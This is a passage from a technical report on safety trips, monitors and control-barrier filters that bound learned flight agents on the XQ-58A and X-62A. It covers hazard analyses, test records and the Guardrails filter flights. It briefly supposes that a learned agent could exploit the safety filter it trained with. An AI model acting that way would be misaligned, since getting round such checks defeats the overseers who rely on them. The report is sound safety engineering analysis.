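The limiter passes all six commands and clips the next, which would be about 114, to 90. If the agent keeps commanding harder rolls, the limiter turns the growing oscillation into a steady one, with the aircraft rolling between about 48 degrees of bank one way and 42 the other. Height and speed may change so little that no trip fires. An agent could get into this state if the real aircraft responded more slowly than the simulated one, so that each correction came too late. The risk was plausible for the XQ-58A, whose agents and airframe came from separate programmes.

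Bowers and Thomas recommend a mechanism to prevent unsafe manoeuvres but don't specify one. The NF-15B's floating limiter used past commands, but it was built to catch commands that kept moving in one direction, so using past commands is not enough by itself. A check for oscillations would have to count large reversals, and it would need careful tuning because an agent in a dogfight may need to reverse its roll.

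### Limits that the team could not move

The team could not easily change the altitude and speed limits at which the flight computer disabled the agent, so they could test this cutoff only by flying the aircraft to the real limits.

If the altitude trip is fixed at 1,500 metres, the team has to let the agent descend to that height to test it. If the trip then fails, the aircraft is already at the lowest height considered safe. With an adjustable trip, the team could set it to 4,500 metres for one flight and have the agent descend gently through that height. If the trip failed, the remote pilot would have 3,000 metres to take over before the aircraft reached 1,500 metres.

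Fixed limits are also a problem when the cleared envelope is smaller than the region they enclose. If the team wants to keep one test above 4,000 metres but the fixed limit trips at 1,500 metres, the remote pilot has to enforce the higher floor by hand. In a 20-degree dive at 200 metres per second, if the pilot takes three seconds to notice and react, the aircraft descends another 205 metres before the recovery starts.

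Bowers and Thomas recommend making limits flexible and involving testers early in the design. Flexible limits add a risk, because someone can enter the wrong number. The Have Leash study requires the interface to make the units obvious and check that the crew's values for the geofence and separation distance are reasonable.

Have Leash also has a safer way to test its collision protection. The leader can be a computer simulation whose position goes to the wingman as if it were a real aircraft, so the wingman cannot collide with it if the filter fails. The team would also test the filter with a scripted controller instead of the network, so that the team could choose when the filter has to act.

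### A pilot who cannot tell who is flying

The XQ-58A's remote pilot could see whether "autonomy mode" was on, but could not directly see what the agent was doing. The agent was not always in control in autonomy mode, because it also had to request control and the flight computer had to consent. MIT AeroAstro's *"Safety implications of autonomous vehicles" wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium* notes that control of the drone passed between a human, a conventional autopilot and the AI software during a sortie, which left several opportunities for confusion.

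One possible sequence is:

1. The remote pilot turns on autonomy mode.
2. The agent requests control, receives it, and starts a descending turn.
3. The agent exceeds a limit and disables itself.
4. The display still shows that autonomy mode is on, so the pilot waits for the agent to level off.

If the automatic levelling manoeuvre starts, the pilot is merely confused, but if it doesn't, the aircraft keeps descending while the pilot waits. A pilot can also make the opposite mistake. After turning on autonomy mode and seeing the drone fly smoothly, the pilot may credit the agent before it has taken control, and will then be surprised by the first abrupt command.

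Bowers and Thomas recommend an unambiguous indication of the agent's status. Hobbs and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for Have Leash, where the analysis helped show that the crew needed signals for the network's status and the source of commands the selector was using. They warn that if the display wrongly shows that the trips have not switched control to the pilot, the pilot may not know that they have to fly. The Have Leash researchers could still correct the omission by adding lines to a diagram, whereas the XQ-58A's design was already fixed.

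### Why procedures are a heavy-handed fix

Bowers and Thomas conclude that the three-part framework was "effective but imperfect". The aircraft's mechanisms would not have prevented every likely problem, but the team could compensate by adding or changing test procedures. Bowers and Thomas call that approach heavy-handed and say some problems needed "band-aids" because the design could no longer change. They recommend doing the analysis during design.

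Procedures are an imprecise safeguard. Without a mechanism to detect a steep bank combined with a hard pull, a team could forbid steep banks, raise the minimum altitude, or tell the remote pilot to disable the agent whenever it rolls past 90 degrees. All three would also prevent many harmless manoeuvres, and with them much of the testing. Procedures also depend heavily on the remote pilot, who on the XQ-58A lacked the information to tell whether the agent was flying.

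### What the analysis cannot count

McCafferty and Bumgardner call STPA a qualitative method, in which hazards do not depend on a probability of failure, so it does not estimate how often anything will go wrong. Their team examined 33 control actions and found 73 ways they could be unsafe, but these may differ greatly in how often they happen, if they happen at all. The count also depends on how finely the team divides the commands.

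The list may be incomplete. McCafferty and Bumgardner left out unsafe actions that required several failures at once, so they could match each remedy to a particular command. They also found it hard to identify specific hardware and software failures with the method. Leaving out combinations kept the analysis manageable, but an aircraft with several layers of protection is most likely to crash when several things fail together.

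Hobbs and colleagues say designers should set acceptable rates of needless and missed interventions, but their analysis can't determine those rates or show that a design meets them. To estimate a design's actual rates, the team has to count these errors in simulation, fault injection or flight.

One successful flight adds very little to that count. Even if the agents flew the XQ-58A for all three hours of its mission without a dangerous failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be about one per hour. The Air Force Research Laboratory nevertheless said the mission "proved out a multi-layer safety framework".

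## Flight tests of learned agents behind safety trips

Learned agents have flown the X-62A in several test campaigns since December 2022, with safety pilots on board who could disengage them. The Air Current reports that the aircraft's safety trips were proven in the late 1990s. The trips did not change when the aircraft received new computers and software in 2022 to run machine-learning models.

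### Trips made for unproven control laws

The X-62A needed safety trips long before it ran a neural network, because its main job was to imitate other aircraft. It has a second flight control system, the variable stability system, which runs in parallel with the normal F-16 one. Once the crew engages this system in flight, it has almost full authority over the tail surfaces, ailerons, rudder, flaps and thrust. A pilot in the front seat can then test the handling of another aircraft or an experimental control law, while the safety pilot in the back seat can take over at any time.

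Safety trips have to protect the aircraft if an experimental control law is unstable or if an engineer has given one of its corrections the wrong sign. They have to do this without any information about how the control law works, so they suit a learned agent equally well.

In the first flights, the agents flew the X-62A while it simulated an ordinary F-16. Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, writes that agents in the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme controlled the stick, rudder and throttle, while the flight control system moved the control surfaces. Search cites earlier work suggesting that an agent would probably fail if it had to move the surfaces directly.

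After a trip, the safety pilot takes control and the aircraft flies like an ordinary F-16 again, much as a trip on the NF-15B restored its conventional control laws. On the XQ-58A, a pilot on the ground took over.

### What a trip feels like

Bill Gray, chief test pilot of the US Air Force Test Pilot School, was a safety pilot for ACE. He told The Air Current that a trip can be "disconcerting", because "things still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better".

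In the earlier example of a 20-degree dive at 200 metres per second, a 4 g pull-up raises the flight path by about 8.4 degrees a second, so the aircraft keeps losing height for more than two seconds even if the recovery starts at once. For the first second, a working recovery looks much like a failed one. The safety pilot has to wait long enough to tell which it is, but take over while there is still enough height to recover by hand.

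Gray nevertheless says that the trips protect the aircraft very well. According to him, every flight test with the agents was rated "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than normal F-16 flying. In the same interview he calls the agents "completely unproven", so the rating depends on the trips, the safety pilot and the tightly constrained test conditions rather than on the agents' reliability.

Shield AI, which developed some of the agents, gives two of those constraints in *Autonomy for the World*. The "knock-it-off" criteria it lists, the conditions for ending a practice fight, included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet from other aircraft. The ground at Edwards Air Force Base is about 2,300 feet above sea level. If the 10,000 feet are also measured from sea level, an aircraft at the minimum altitude had about 2,350 metres below it, more than four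 times the height needed to recover from the 45-degree dive in the earlier table.

The Air Force was confident enough in this arrangement to let Secretary Frank Kendall, its most senior civilian, fly in the aircraft's front seat in May 2024 (Air Force News Service, *SECAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*). But "low risk" was the test team's judgement, and the agents had flown far too few hours for anyone to check it against an accident rate.

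### From simulated dogfights to a real opponent

DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, used dogfighting (close-range air combat) in its ACE programme to study how far pilots can trust an autonomous aircraft. The programme's agents started in simulators, where one beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none in 2020.

Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that those early agents had not yet trained on the rules that keep a pilot from breaking the jet, or on combat training rules. If a simulator permits a 12 g turn and rewards only victory, training will favour that turn whenever it helps to win. On the X-62A, the same command would at best trigger a safety trip and end the test point. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* that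 the team added structural limits before live flight.

The first live campaign ran from 1 to 16 December 2022 and consisted of 12 flights, according to an Air Force Research Laboratory release. ACE shared the flights with the laboratory's own Autonomous Air Combat Operations programme. ACE's agents dogfought simulated opponents, while the laboratory's agents fought a simulated opponent from beyond visual range. Using simulated opponents let the team learn how the agents behaved in the air before taking on the risk of a mid-air collision. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) names four developers whose agents flew for ACE: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) puts the time flown by an agent at more than 17 hours.

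More flights followed in April 2023, and in September the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The agents flew defensive manoeuvres first, then offensive ones, including head-on engagements. This order made sense because the pursuer largely controls the distance in a chase, and the human pilot was the pursuer while the agent was defending.

Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, as the head-on approach suggests, they were just over a second apart, which is too little time for a safety pilot to do much. The trips may not help either, because the quantities that Hobbs and colleagues give as examples, such as angle of attack and roll rate, describe the aircraft's own motion. An aircraft can be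 well inside those limits while on course to hit another one. Safe separation therefore depended on how the team set up each engagement, the human pilot in the other F-16, and what the agent had learned in training.

According to Shield AI, pilots on early flights found that this training had left the agent closing in too aggressively for a gunshot, and they suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance. The company doesn't give the formula, but such a rule might limit the closing speed, in metres per second, to a tenth of the distance in metres left before the 1,000-foot minimum. The agent could then close at 60 metres per second with 600 metres to go, but only at 10 with 100 metres to go.

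Shield AI says adding the constraint to training immediately improved precision and safety, but gives no figures. It also required agents to win more than 90% of offensive fights and lose fewer than 10% of defensive ones, with near-zero safety violations. These aims can conflict, because an agent that flies closer to its limits will often fight better.

### Changing the agent and keeping the trips

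Kohler writes that the ACE team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. (He gives 21 as the total, while Air & Space Forces Magazine says that the aircraft flew 21 missions before the dogfights began.)

Changes on this scale were practical because the safety case depends mainly on the trips. Suppose one version of an agent never commands more than 5 g and the next commands 9 g. The same trip covers both and is followed by the same recovery, so the engineers don't have to repeat the analysis.

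An official of the Air Force Research Laboratory's programme said the trip system's design was key to faster testing. His team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly it again within hours, "without encountering airworthiness or safety issues". In December 2022 engineers switched between the two programmes' agents in minutes. Engineers also loaded agents from laptops beside the aircraft, and sometimes loaded them after take-off. DARPA had planned a phase with smaller aircraft before the full-size ones, but Hefron says using the X-62A let the programme skip that phase, saving a year or more.

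A new agent still needs the usual simulator and hardware tests before it flies. These tests can show whether it is likely to trip more often than the last version and so lose the team more flight time.

Reusing the trips also assumes that their margins are wide enough for a learned agent. As the overshoots in earlier sections showed, the margin between a trip and the real limit has to cover the fastest approach to that limit. Margins set for the most violent commands that the flight control system will accept would cover any agent. But if the engineers set them from experience with human pilots, an agent might reach the limit faster than they allowed for, for example by reversing a full roll command several times a second. Gray's confidence in the trips suggests that the margins have been adequate so far, but The Air Current doesn't explain how the engineers chose them.

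The X-62A has carried a system that adjusts the controls during flight. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demos Revolutionary Adaptive Flight Control* describes it as able to learn "on the fly", much like the network on the NF-15B. A safety case for one version of such a system would be out of date before the aircraft landed. The company's account doesn't mention the safety trips or whether they ever disengaged the system.

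### Evading a simulated missile

In late 2025 the X-62A flew a task that takes an agent closer to its limits. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) describes how the aircraft received a simulated warning of a surface-to-air missile and the agent flew an evasive manoeuvre without pilot input. The project, Have Remy, was a collaboration between the Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works. The Aviationist notes that, as on earlier flights, test pilots were there to disengage the agent if necessary.

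Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports that students at the school flew the agents through more than 100 test points. It describes the task as manoeuvring "at the limits" of the aircraft's flight envelope. Nuisance trips are most likely there, because a little sensor noise can bring a reading to the trip value. A team can avoid these trips by training the agent to a lower limit, but the agent then turns less tightly and may not escape the missile. Lockheed Martin doesn't say how close to the trips its agents flew, or how many of the test points ended early.

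Lockheed Martin concludes that the agents' behaviour carried over well from simulation to the aircraft. It also says that the students gave feedback on new algorithms that monitor how closely an agent in flight reproduces its simulated performance. Such a monitor could detect problems that a trip would miss. For example, the oscillation on the NF-15B would have stayed inside the roll-rate limits but might have stood out in a comparison with a simulated flight. However, a large difference doesn't always mean danger, and some difference is normal, as the first ACE flights showed. The company does not say that the algorithms could disengage an agent.

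### Intercepts with a live sensor

According to Search, the agent in the ACE flights received its opponent's data directly, as fewer than 100 numbers, and did not have to work them out from sensor readings. The agent also did not have to find its opponent, and human operators locked on to the targets.

This changed in April 2026, when the Test Pilot School flew a programme called HAVE HEAT. The X-62A carried Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that tracked a T-38 jet and passed the data to an agent. The agent flew the X-62A into position to intercept the T-38. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, after three months of integration and ground tests. An Air Force spokesman says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* that the agent also locked on to the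 targets itself.

A live sensor can give the agent wrong data or none. Search notes that infrared cameras can lose a target when it doesn't stand out against the sky. If the agent keeps turning towards the last known position, or follows a false target, its commands may differ greatly from those in simulation. A trip on load factor or angle of attack works just as well then, because it does not use the infrared data.

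The trips offer less protection against a collision. If the sensor data made the T-38 appear 300 metres further away than it was, the agent could fly a smooth 2 g turn, well within the envelope limits, and arrive much too close. A separation monitor would help only if it got the T-38's position from another source, such as a data link. Neither Lockheed Martin nor the Air Force explains how the team guarded against a collision in these flights, or whether any intercept ended early.

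### How often trips ended a test

Officials have repeatedly said that pilots did not need to take over from the agents. Kohler reports that pilots never used the safety switch during the dogfights, and Hefron says that they never had to take control from the AI in the earlier flights. DARPA goes further in a video cited in Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024), claiming that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight.

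The statements about pilots do not cover automatic trips, and a flight could have several without the pilot touching the safety switch. Neither the press reports nor the Air Force, DARPA and company accounts of these flights give the number of trips, so readers cannot calculate a rate of nuisance trips from them. The test team will have recorded the trips, and specialist flight-test papers may contain a count.

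The missing number matters because very different trip rates could produce the same results. HAVE HEAT averaged more than three intercepts per flight, but the agent may have completed every intercept it started, or the crew may have repeated several after trips. In the earlier calculation, a team that lost 40% of its test points to trips still completed 12 an hour and could have reported a successful campaign.

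Even the absence of manual takeovers is weak evidence of how often one would be needed in future. If pilots took over in none of 21 similar flights, the true rate could still be as high as about one flight in seven, at the 95% confidence level used earlier. The flights were also not that similar, because the team kept changing the software and the figure combines agents from several developers. Any single version therefore has a much shorter record.

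The trips can build a longer record than any one agent, because they stayed the same while the agents changed. Each time a trip fires, it tests the protection. After 300 trips, all with safe recoveries, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such trips would fail. The aircraft has served the Test Pilot School for more than two decades, so its trips may well have fired that often, mostly with human pilots and experimental control laws.

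That record would mainly cover ordinary trips, in which the sensors and the switch work and only the controller goes wrong. A stuck sensor or a failed switch is much rarer, and even decades of flying may never include one that coincides with a dangerous command. The public accounts of the agent flights don't mention deliberately injecting such faults, so they provide no evidence of how the trips would perform under them.

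In all these flights a safety pilot could take over if the trips failed, but an operational uncrewed fighter would have nobody on board to do that. James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, told Breaking Defense in 2024 that there was no way to get flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning, even though the dogfights had by then taken place without a reported accident.

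## Filters that alter commands, in theory and in flight

A safety trip on the X-62A ends the test point, and the crew loses about five and a half minutes, based on the figures used earlier. A safety filter can often prevent this delay. If an agent dives towards its altitude floor, the filter raises the commanded load factor for a few seconds while the agent stays engaged and continues the manoeuvre.

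The team learns little about the agent while the aircraft is flying the filter's commands. If the filter is active for most of a test point, the flight is safe but yields hardly any data. The agent may also react badly to the filter, because the aircraft no longer responds as it did in training. If the agent issues more extreme commands each time the filter limits it, the two may work against each other until the crew ends the test point anyway.

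### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

The designer first chooses a safety function h(x), where x is the aircraft's state, so that h(x) ≥ 0 in every state that counts as safe. If an aircraft that starts with h ≥ 0 always keeps h ≥ 0, the safe region is forward invariant.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that forward invariance depends on the controller as well as the aircraft. For example, an aircraft 150 metres above its floor, in a 20-degree dive at 200 metres per second, is safe if its controller will pull 4 g, because it then needs 82 metres of altitude to level off. If the controller pulls only 2 g, the aircraft needs about 246 metres, so it will go through the floor.

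A filter keeps h from going negative by limiting how fast it can fall. It allows only commands that satisfy

ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0

where ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is a function that is zero at h = 0 and grows with h. Engineers call h a control barrier function if some permitted command always satisfies this condition. The simplest choice is α(h) = kh. With k = 0.5 per second, at least 61% of the margin is left after one second and 37% after two. At h = 0 the margin may not shrink at all.

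The rule of thumb for dogfights in the previous section limits the closing speed to a tenth of the distance left. This is the barrier condition with k = 0.1, where h is the distance left and ḣ is minus the closing speed.

### The nearest safe command

Many commands may satisfy the condition, and the filter sends the one closest to the agent's command u_des. At every time step it solves

minimise |u − u_des|²

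subject to ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0, with u within the command limits.

This is a quadratic programme, an optimisation problem with a squared cost and linear constraints, which a computer can solve quickly. The constraint is linear because the usual aircraft models are linear in the command. *Quadratic Programming Approach to Flight Envelope Protection Using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) applies this standard form to the flight envelope. If the model isn't linear in the command, the problem can become much harder. *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (2025) covers such cases.

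With several commands, "closest" depends on how the designer weights them. Load factor and roll rate have different units, so the designer has to decide how many degrees per second of roll rate count as much as 1 g. This weighting determines whether the filter mainly changes the agent's pull or its roll.

Choosing h also takes care. Height above the floor seems the obvious choice, but its rate of change is the aircraft's vertical speed, which a load factor command changes only after a delay. The condition would then contain no command to choose. A better h is the height that would be left after a pull-up. For a wings-level dive at angle γ and a 4 g pull-up, the earlier formula gives

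h = height above floor − V² (1 − cos γ) / (3g)

If the load factor follows the command at once, the same approximation gives

ḣ = −V sin γ × (4 − Nz) / 3

At 1 g the margin shrinks as fast as the aircraft descends, and at 4 g it stops shrinking because the aircraft is already flying its recovery. The barrier condition becomes

Nz ≥ 4 − 3kh / (V sin γ)

Suppose the aircraft is in the same 20-degree dive at 200 metres per second, but now 200 metres above the floor. The pull-up needs 82 metres, so h is 118 metres, and with k = 0.5 the lowest permitted load factor is about 1.4 g. The filter raises a 1 g command to 1.4 g and passes a 3 g command unchanged. As long as h is not negative, the lowest permitted load factor never exceeds 4 g, so a safe command always exists within the limits.

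If the agent holds 1 g through the dive, this filter starts to act 219 metres above the floor, while the trip discussed earlier, with a one-second delay, could start as late as 150 metres. The filter's first correction is tiny, however. Doubling k lowers the filter's starting point to 150 metres too, but the correction then has to build up faster.

### Simulating the way out

This example has a simple formula because the wings are level and there is only one limit. For a banked aircraft approaching a geofence and an altitude floor together, engineers generally have no formula for h. The filter that Singletary and colleagues flew on the X-62A, called Guardrails, calculates h by simulation instead:

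1. It simulates the backup manoeuvre for a set time, starting from the aircraft's current state.
2. It finds the smallest margin to any limit along the simulated path.
3. It checks how far inside a "backup safe set" the path ends. This is a small region in which the backup manoeuvre can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely.
4. It takes the smaller of these two values as h.

In the example of the dive, simulating the pull-up would give the same 118 metres as the formula.

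A quadratic programme would also need to know how h changes with each of the state variables. For a simulated h, this means calculating how a small change in each variable would alter the whole simulated path, and the work grows quickly with the number of variables. Guardrails avoids it by using only the value of h to blend two commands:

u = (1 − λ) u_desired + λ u_backup

λ = exp(−β max(0, h))

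The desired command comes from the pilot or agent. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the desired command passes almost unchanged. At h = 0, λ is 1 and the backup manoeuvre has full control. The constant β sets how close to the limit the handover takes place.

The table compares the two methods for the 20-degree dive. The agent commands 1 g throughout, and the backup is a 4 g pull-up. The value of β, 0.01 per metre, is invented.

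| Height above floor | h | Sent by quadratic programme (k = 0.5) | λ | Sent by blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 218 m | 1.0 g | 0.11 | 1.3 g |
| 200 m | 118 m | 1.4 g | 0.31 | 1.9 g |
| 150 m | 68 m | 2.5 g | 0.51 | 2.5 g |
| 100 m | 18 m | 3.6 g | 0.84 | 3.5 g |
| 82 m | 0 m | 4.0 g | 1.00 | 4.0 g |

Near the floor, blending and the quadratic programme send almost the same commands. Higher up, blending changes commands that the quadratic programme would leave unchanged. Blending is easier to compute, but its output is generally not the safe command closest to the controller's.

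The backup manoeuvre also affects how early the filter acts. On the X-62A it was a level 180-degree turn to the left or right, whichever was shorter. The turn's radius is V²/(g tan φ) at speed V and bank angle φ. At 200 metres per second, that is about 2,350 metres at 60 degrees of bank and 1,090 metres at 75 degrees. An aircraft heading straight for a geofence has to start the manoeuvre more than one radius away, because it also takes time to roll. A steeper bank would let the filter wait longer, but a level turn at 75 degrees takes 3.9 g.

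A quadrotor can stop in mid-air, and in earlier tests that Singletary and colleagues describe, the backup manoeuvre was to brake. A quadrotor flying at over 100 kilometres per hour stopped without crossing the fence.

### Why the aircraft stays inside

The filter keeps h from going below zero. To leave the safe region, the aircraft has to pass through h = 0, where λ is 1 and the filter sends exactly the backup command, regardless of the pilot's or agent's input. The aircraft then follows the path the filter has just simulated, on which no margin is negative, and ends in a region where the backup manoeuvre can keep it safe.

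The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The aircraft starts with h ≥ 0.
- It responds as the model predicts.
- The backup manoeuvre really can keep the aircraft safe after the simulation ends.
- The commands don't change abruptly with the aircraft's state, although the pilot or agent may change its mind abruptly from one moment to the next.

The third assumption is easy to overlook. The paper's example of a backup safe set for the X-62A is the set of states in which the 180-degree turn is complete. That set is enough if the aircraft can then fly level, away from a single straight fence, for as long as necessary. In a small enclosed test range, the aircraft would soon reach the opposite fence, so the backup maneuver would have to be something like a continuous circle.

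### Fourteen attempts to break the limits

The team flew the filter with the US Air Force Test Pilot School between 9 and 20 September 2024, completing 14 test points in five flights. To the researchers' knowledge, it was the first use of a control barrier function on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. A human pilot supplied the commands and deliberately tried to break the limits. The paper shows six of the tests in detail:

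| Limits | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The command stayed within the limits, and the measured load factor exceeded them by fractions of a g |
| 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then descend through the floor | The aircraft stayed between them but bounced gently near the limits |
| Geofence | Flew straight at the fence, then rolled hard towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the fence and stayed there |
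| Geofence and floor | Approached both at once with the nose about 5 degrees down | The aircraft banked to about 60 degrees, pulled up at 1 to 3 g and crossed neither |
| Geofence, floor and load factor (two tests) | Attacked the fence repeatedly, in one test during a 10-minute run | The fence and floor held, and the load factor overshot slightly |

The pilot kept much more control in the altitude test than in the geofence test. In the altitude test, λ stayed below 1, so the pilot always had some influence, and λ fell quickly whenever the pilot turned back towards the middle of the band. While the pilot was rolling towards the geofence, λ was close to 1, so the aircraft flew the backup manoeuvre with almost no influence from the pilot.

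The tests with combined limits were the most demanding. In one, the filter banked the aircraft to 75 degrees beside the fence. Level flight at that angle takes 3.9 g, so a 4 g limit leaves almost no extra lift to stop a descent. To pull up harder, the aircraft has to reduce its bank, which widens the turn. Guardrails handles this conflict without a separate rule because it simulates the whole manoeuvre and uses the smallest margin to any limit.

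In tests by Singletary and colleagues, the filter satisfied the altitude and geofence constraints, but the load factor slightly exceeded its limits. They report a 100% success rate on the test points, and it is reasonable to call the tests successful because the excess was small and the pilot had requested far more. However, they also write that the filter satisfied the prescribed constraints in all tests, which is not true of the load factor.

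### Protection against freedom

The load factor overshot because the team clamped only the command, and the actual aircraft responds less simply than their model. Suppose its load factor behaves like a moderately damped spring that overshoots a sudden change by 9.5%. A pull from 1 to 4 g would then peak at about 4.3 g. To keep the peak at 4 g, the team would have to clamp the command at about 3.7 g, and the pilot would lose 0.3 g in a sustained turn, where there is no overshoot.

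Singletary and colleagues suggest either such a margin or a more accurate model with a limit on the load factor itself. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) takes the second approach for a missile. Its filter alters the reference signal that an ordinary controller follows, much as Guardrails alters a load factor command before the lower layers carry it out. The paper converts the load limit into a limit on angle of attack that varies with speed, so the filter constrains the missile's state as well as its commands.

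The blending caused the bouncing. As the pilot pushed towards the floor, the predicted margin shrank and λ rose, so the backup manoeuvre raised the nose. The margin then grew, λ fell, and the pilot's push lowered the nose again. The team could have reduced the bouncing by giving the backup more control near the limit or making it more aggressive, but chose not to because they wanted the pilot to keep enough authority there.

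The filter also began to act relatively far from the altitude floor. This is similar to a nuisance trip but much less disruptive, because the pilot keeps partial control. A better backup manoeuvre or a larger β would help. With β at 0.01 per metre, the pilot loses 10% of control when the margin is 230 metres and half when it is 69 metres. Doubling β moves these points to 115 and 35 metres. The pilot then keeps most of the control for longer, but the handover happens over half the distance, which could make the bouncing worse.

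These faults all involve a tradeoff between protection and pilot control. A lower clamp would prevent the overshoot and a stronger backup would reduce the bouncing, but both take control from the pilot. A filter that acts later leaves the pilot more control but less room for errors in the model. A team testing an agent might choose differently from a team with a human pilot, because only the human might object to losing control. But the team testing an agent still wants to see what it does near the limit, so it also has a reason to keep the filter's corrections small.

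### A human pilot in place of a network

According to its introduction, the paper demonstrates supervision of both human pilots and AI-based flight controllers, but a human pilot flew all the tests it reports. In theory this makes little difference, because the proof covers arbitrary commands from either. The pilot's deliberate attacks were also in some ways a harder test than flying by a well-behaved agent.

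The difference between a pilot and an agent matters where the real aircraft departs from the model. A pilot moves a stick and feels the response, while an agent can change its command from 0.2 to 4 g in one time step, and do so repeatedly. With the same 9.5% overshoot, a single jump of that size would peak at nearly 4.4 g. An agent could also exploit the filter in ways no pilot would think of, particularly if it trained with the filter on and learned to rely on it. The flights therefore support the claim that the filter can handle a hostile pilot, but they are weaker evidence that it can handle an agent, even though an agent could use the same connection to the aircraft.

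The model is another limitation. It has eight state variables: roll, pitch, heading, three-dimensional position, roll rate and load factor. It leaves out airspeed and wind, and assumes angle of attack and sideslip are zero. The researchers argue that simplified models have worked well for filters on drones and walking robots, and they cite theory that could extend the guarantee to the full aircraft. They don't calculate how large the error could be on the X-62A.

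Leaving out airspeed led to rapid losses of speed in some tests, and the researchers suggest that limits on pitch and angle of attack might prevent them. Steep turns slow an aircraft down and raise its stall speed. An aircraft that stalls at 120 knots in level flight stalls at about 236 knots in a level turn at 75 degrees of bank. Below that speed it cannot fly the turn that the filter simulates, so the filter would rely on an escape that is no longer possible.

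*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) shows how barrier functions can account for stall. It converts the load factor limit into an angle of attack, then uses the lower of that angle and the stall angle as the limit. For the aircraft above, with a 4 g limit, the stall angle is the stricter limit below 240 knots, and the load factor limit is stricter above that speed. The filter corrects the collision avoidance system's pitch rate commands so that a manoeuvre to avoid the ground doesn't stall or overload the aircraft. The conversion assumes level wings, so it would need more work before it could protect a steep turn along a geofence.

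Fourteen test points is also a small sample. Even if all of them count as successes, the true failure rate could be as high as about one in five, at the 95% confidence level used before. Some points contained several attacks, so the record is stronger than fourteen single trials would be, but the attacks were not independent because they shared an aircraft, a filter and a short test period. The paper doesn't compare the filter with a trip in the same manoeuvres, so it doesn't measure how many test points a filter would save.

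Singletary, the lead author, is co-founder and chief executive of 3Laws, which develops this kind of safety technology for autonomous robots. The Test Pilot School took part in the flights, and the paper reports the overshoot and the bouncing, which counts in its favour. But the researchers chose which six tests to show, and an independent analysis of all 14 would be more convincing.

### The trips outside the filter

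If the filter had sent a dangerous command, the X-62A's own trips would have been the next automatic protection. The paper doesn't describe the trips or their settings, but the aircraft's design suggests where they were.

A diagram in *VISTA Software Enabled Control Overview* (Thurling and Landers, 2001) shows commands from the experimental system passing through the F-16's digital flight control computer on their way to the actuators. It places the automatic monitors and the pilot's means of disengagement at that computer. The experimental system's computers were "NOT safety of flight critical", and engineers could change their software and have the aircraft ready to fly in less than an hour, which is sensible only if the protection is elsewhere.

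The Air Current reported that the 2022 upgrade left the safety trips unchanged, and Guardrails sent its commands to the interface module. Guardrails therefore probably sat upstream of the trips and could not have disabled them. Singletary and colleagues list avoiding safety trips among the aims of the load factor test, which also implies that the trips were active.

Thurling and Landers give the load factor limits with the experimental system engaged as +6.8 and −2.44 g. If the trips still used those values in 2024, an overshoot from 4 to 4.3 g left another 2.5 g before a trip. A margin that large is good for testing a filter, because the filter can miss its limit by a lot without causing a trip. A team flying an agent up to 6.5 g would have only 0.3 g to spare, so even a small overshoot might cause one.

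The pilot remained a further safeguard. In the test that combined a geofence with an altitude floor, the pilot ended the test after about 140 seconds by taking over and disengaging the filter. This backup matters most at a geofence, because an aircraft can cross one in smooth, level flight without approaching any limit on load factor or angle of attack.

### Filters around learned controllers

In April 2026 the Test Pilot School came closer to testing such protection with an agent. In a programme called HAVE HOLIDAYS, it installed a third-party autonomous agent on the X-62A and tested what Kohler calls "enhanced safety rules", meant to keep autonomous vehicles within limits the user sets. The programme ran in parallel with the HAVE HEAT intercepts.

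User-adjustable limits would address a weakness that the hazard analysis found in the XQ-58A, whose test team could not easily change its altitude and speed limits. With a filter like Guardrails, the team could raise the floor for one test by changing one number, and the filter would automatically find the new margin by simulating the backup manoeuvre. The team would still have to check that the manoeuvre works inside the new limits, because a turn that fits in a large test range may not fit in a small one.

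Kohler doesn't say whether the rules trip, clip or filter the commands, or whether they supervised the third-party agent. Neither he nor the August 2026 report in Aerospace Testing International gives any results for the rules. The test is evidence that the school is working on adjustable protection for autonomous aircraft, but it doesn't yet show that the protection works.

Industry is also testing run time assurance in flight. Logan (2025), a senior director of engineering at Shield AI, describes flight tests of protection for the company's Hivemind autonomy software. The system combines ground collision avoidance with a function for staying well clear of other aircraft, and the company planned to add airborne collision avoidance. Logan writes that each flight reinforces the company's confidence that Hivemind can meet the standards for certified flight. This is a developer's assessment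 of its own product, and the number of interventions and the share that were needed would help check it.

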